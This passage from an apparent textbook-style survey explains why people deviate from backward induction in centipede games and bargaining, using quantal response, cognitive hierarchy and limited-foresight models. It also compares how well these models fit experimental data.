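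How a game is framed may also affect whether people try to work backwards. Pairs who played the centipede game before the races solved the harder race at the first step 6% of the time, compared with 20% for pairs who played the races first. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the centipede game made people think about cooperation, although the players may simply have been tired.

Failure to look ahead plays a larger role in bargaining. In 2002 Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer, Sankar Sen and Talia Rymon published an experiment in which two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. The sum was $5 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. If the players hadn't agreed after three rounds, they got nothing. In the last round, a selfish responder would accept almost nothing, so the proposer could keep about $1.25. In the second round, the other player would therefore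 have to offer $1.25 and could keep $1.25. So in the first round, the proposer should offer $1.25 and keep $3.75.

The computer screen hid the three sums until a player moved the cursor over them, so the experimenters could record what people looked at and for how long. Players concentrated on the first round and sometimes made an offer without checking the later sums. Their offers were usually well above $1.25. The experimenters then had people bargain with a computer program that played the equilibrium strategy, to remove concern for the opponent. Offers fell but stayed above the equilibrium. After a short lesson in backward induction, people's offers to the program came close to the equilibrium.

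Because people played against a program, fairness was irrelevant and they had no reason to doubt their opponent's rationality. The remaining gap between their play and equilibrium therefore came mainly from difficulty with calculation, and teaching removed most of it. Levitt and colleagues cite this study as evidence that both limited reasoning and concern for others move people away from equilibrium.

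### Quantal response

*Quantal response equilibrium*, which McKelvey and Palfrey developed in the 1990s, assumes that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often than cheap ones. They also know how often others make mistakes and allow for this. In the version for game trees, a player at node *h* chooses action *a* with probability

P(*a* | *h*) = exp(λu(*a*)) / Σ exp(λu(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all actions *b* available at *h*. Here u(*a*) is the expected payoff from *a* once play has reached *h*, given everyone's later mistakes. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0, players choose completely at random, and as λ grows, their behaviour approaches a sequential equilibrium.

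When λ = 1 in the four-move centipede with Ann and Bob, Bob gets 6 by stopping at move 4 and 5 by passing, so he stops with probability 0.73. Ann therefore expects 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 6 = 3.81 from passing at move 3, only slightly less than the 4 she gets by stopping, and she stops with probability 0.55. Bob then expects 4.23 from passing at move 2, more than the 4 he gets by stopping, so he stops with probability 0.44. At move 1, Ann expects 2.63 from passing and gets 2 by stopping, so she stops with probability 0.35.

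A modest error rate near the end therefore makes it better to pass near the start. The probability of stopping rises from move to move, as it does in the experiments. If λ is 3 instead of 1, Ann stops at move 1 with probability 0.90, close to the equilibrium prediction.

The model also explains passing in the constant-sum games, which altruism couldn't. A player may pass by mistake at first, or in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake later. Both become less likely as passing becomes more expensive.

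### Levels of reasoning

In quantal response, players misjudge their own best action but have accurate beliefs about everyone else. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best responds to level-1 players, and so on. All players above level 0 choose their best action given their beliefs, but their beliefs about how others reason are wrong.

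In a *cognitive hierarchy*, each player believes the others are a mixture of all the levels below their own. Lin and Palfrey extended this idea to dynamic games in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*. In their model, level-0 players choose at random at every node. A player at level *k* starts with correct beliefs about the relative proportions of levels 0 to *k* - 1, ignores the possibility of higher levels, and uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about an opponent's level after each move.

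In the four-move centipede, a level-1 Ann thinks Bob tosses a coin at each move. As in Ben-Porath's analysis, she would pass at move 3, where she expects 4.5 from passing. At move 1 she expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 4.5 = 2.75 from passing, so she passes there too. A level-1 Bob likewise passes at move 2 and stops at move 4.

Now suppose Ann is at level 2 and thinks at the start that Bob is at level 0 with probability 0.44 and at level 1 with probability 0.56. Half of level-0 players pass at move 2, but all level-1 players do. If Bob passes, the probability that he is at level 0 falls to

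(0.44 × ½) / (0.44 × ½ + 0.56) = 0.28.

Only a level-0 Bob might pass at move 4, so Ann now puts the probability that he passes there at 0.14. She expects about 3.4 from passing at move 3, less than the 4 she gets by stopping, so she stops there instead. She still passes at move 1, since Bob will probably pass at move 2 and let her collect the 4.

With these proportions, no player above level 0 in this model stops at move 1, even though they all maximise their expected payoff. They pass because they think some opponents choose at random.

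### Limited foresight

Some people may reason correctly about the next few moves but not look ahead to the end of the game. In *limited foresight* models, a player looks a fixed number of moves ahead, roughly estimates the value of the positions at that horizon, and uses backward induction from there. The horizon moves forward as the game goes on, so a player may abandon an earlier plan after seeing more of the tree.

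Suppose Bob, at move 2 of the centipede, looks no further than Ann's next choice. He estimates the payoffs from a pass at move 3 by averaging the two endings that follow it, which gives 4.5 for Ann and 5.5 for himself. Ann would get only 4 by stopping, so he expects her to pass, and he passes at move 2. If Ann can see one move further than he expects, she knows he will stop at move 4, so she stops at move 3 and he gets only 3.

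The harder version of race to 100 shows the same pattern. About 75% of the chess players who had a chance to bring the total to 89, the last winning total before 100, did so and went on to win. Only 20% brought it to 78 when they had the chance, and 5% to 67. For the winning totals from 23 to 56, the rate was below 3%. Most of the players seem to have looked ahead one or two of their own turns.

Players may also be unsure how far ahead their opponents can look. A player who can look ahead to the end of a centipede game may then pass because the opponent probably can't. In one set of sequential-game experiments, a model with this uncertainty fitted behaviour better than level-k or quantal response models. Concern for others did not affect those results.

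### How well the models fit

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, compared quantal response and cognitive hierarchy directly. In their experiment, 192 people at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, played six different six-move centipedes. Each person played every game in three ways:

- making decisions one at a time as play reached them,
- choosing in advance what to do at every one of their moves, including moves that their own plan ruled out,
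- picking one of four reduced strategies, namely to stop at their first, second or third move or always pass.

Nash equilibrium and its refinements predict stopping at move 1 in all three cases. Play ended on average at about move 3.9 in the first two and 4.0 in the third (7 means both players always passed). The difference is small but statistically significant, and a cognitive hierarchy model predicts its direction. A level-0 player who decides one move at a time stops at the first opportunity half the time, but one who picks among four reduced strategies does so a quarter of the time. Higher-level players expect this, so they wait longer too.

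The size of the effect was harder to predict. Hu and colleagues used a pilot experiment to choose three games where the cognitive hierarchy model predicted a large effect and three where it predicted a small one. They found significant effects in two of the games where the predicted effect was small, but in only one where it was large.

They then fitted the models to all the choices. The *log-likelihood* in the table is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to those choices, so a number closer to zero means a better fit. The row for random play is calculated from the number of choices and options.

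| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Every option equally likely | -5,490 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | -4,270 |
| Quantal response | -3,986 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with quantal response | -3,927 |

The exact equilibrium prediction gives a pass at move 1 a probability of zero, so a single such pass makes its log-likelihood minus infinity. Adding mistakes to the cognitive hierarchy model improves its fit a great deal, while adding levels of reasoning to quantal response improves the fit only slightly. In the version where people specified every move, the combined model did not fit significantly better than quantal response alone.

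Researchers estimate the parameters of models like these from the same data they use to judge the fit, which makes a good fit easier to achieve. Predicting new data is a stricter test. When Hu and colleagues fitted the combined model to the pilot data alone, it correctly identified the two games with the strongest effects, but they did this only after seeing the main results.

Choices alone may also fail to reveal a player's level, so Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, asked about beliefs as well. They had 394 students at Purdue University play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a 75% chance of continuing after every round. Before each game, the students chose one of ten strategies, such as tit for tat or always defecting. Before the first and last games, they also said how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy.

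Two students might both choose to always defect, one because she thinks others choose at random (a level-1 belief) and the other because she expects others to always defect (a level-2 belief). Someone else might choose the same strategy out of confusion, or because permanent defection is an equilibrium.

Gill and Rosokha could classify a substantial fraction of the students as level 1 or level 2 from their choices and beliefs together. Students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2 than level 1, and level 2 was more common in the last game than in the first. The method has to allow some margin of error, and Gill and Rosokha chose the margin that put as many students as possible at exactly one of the two levels, so the share they classified is the highest this method can give.
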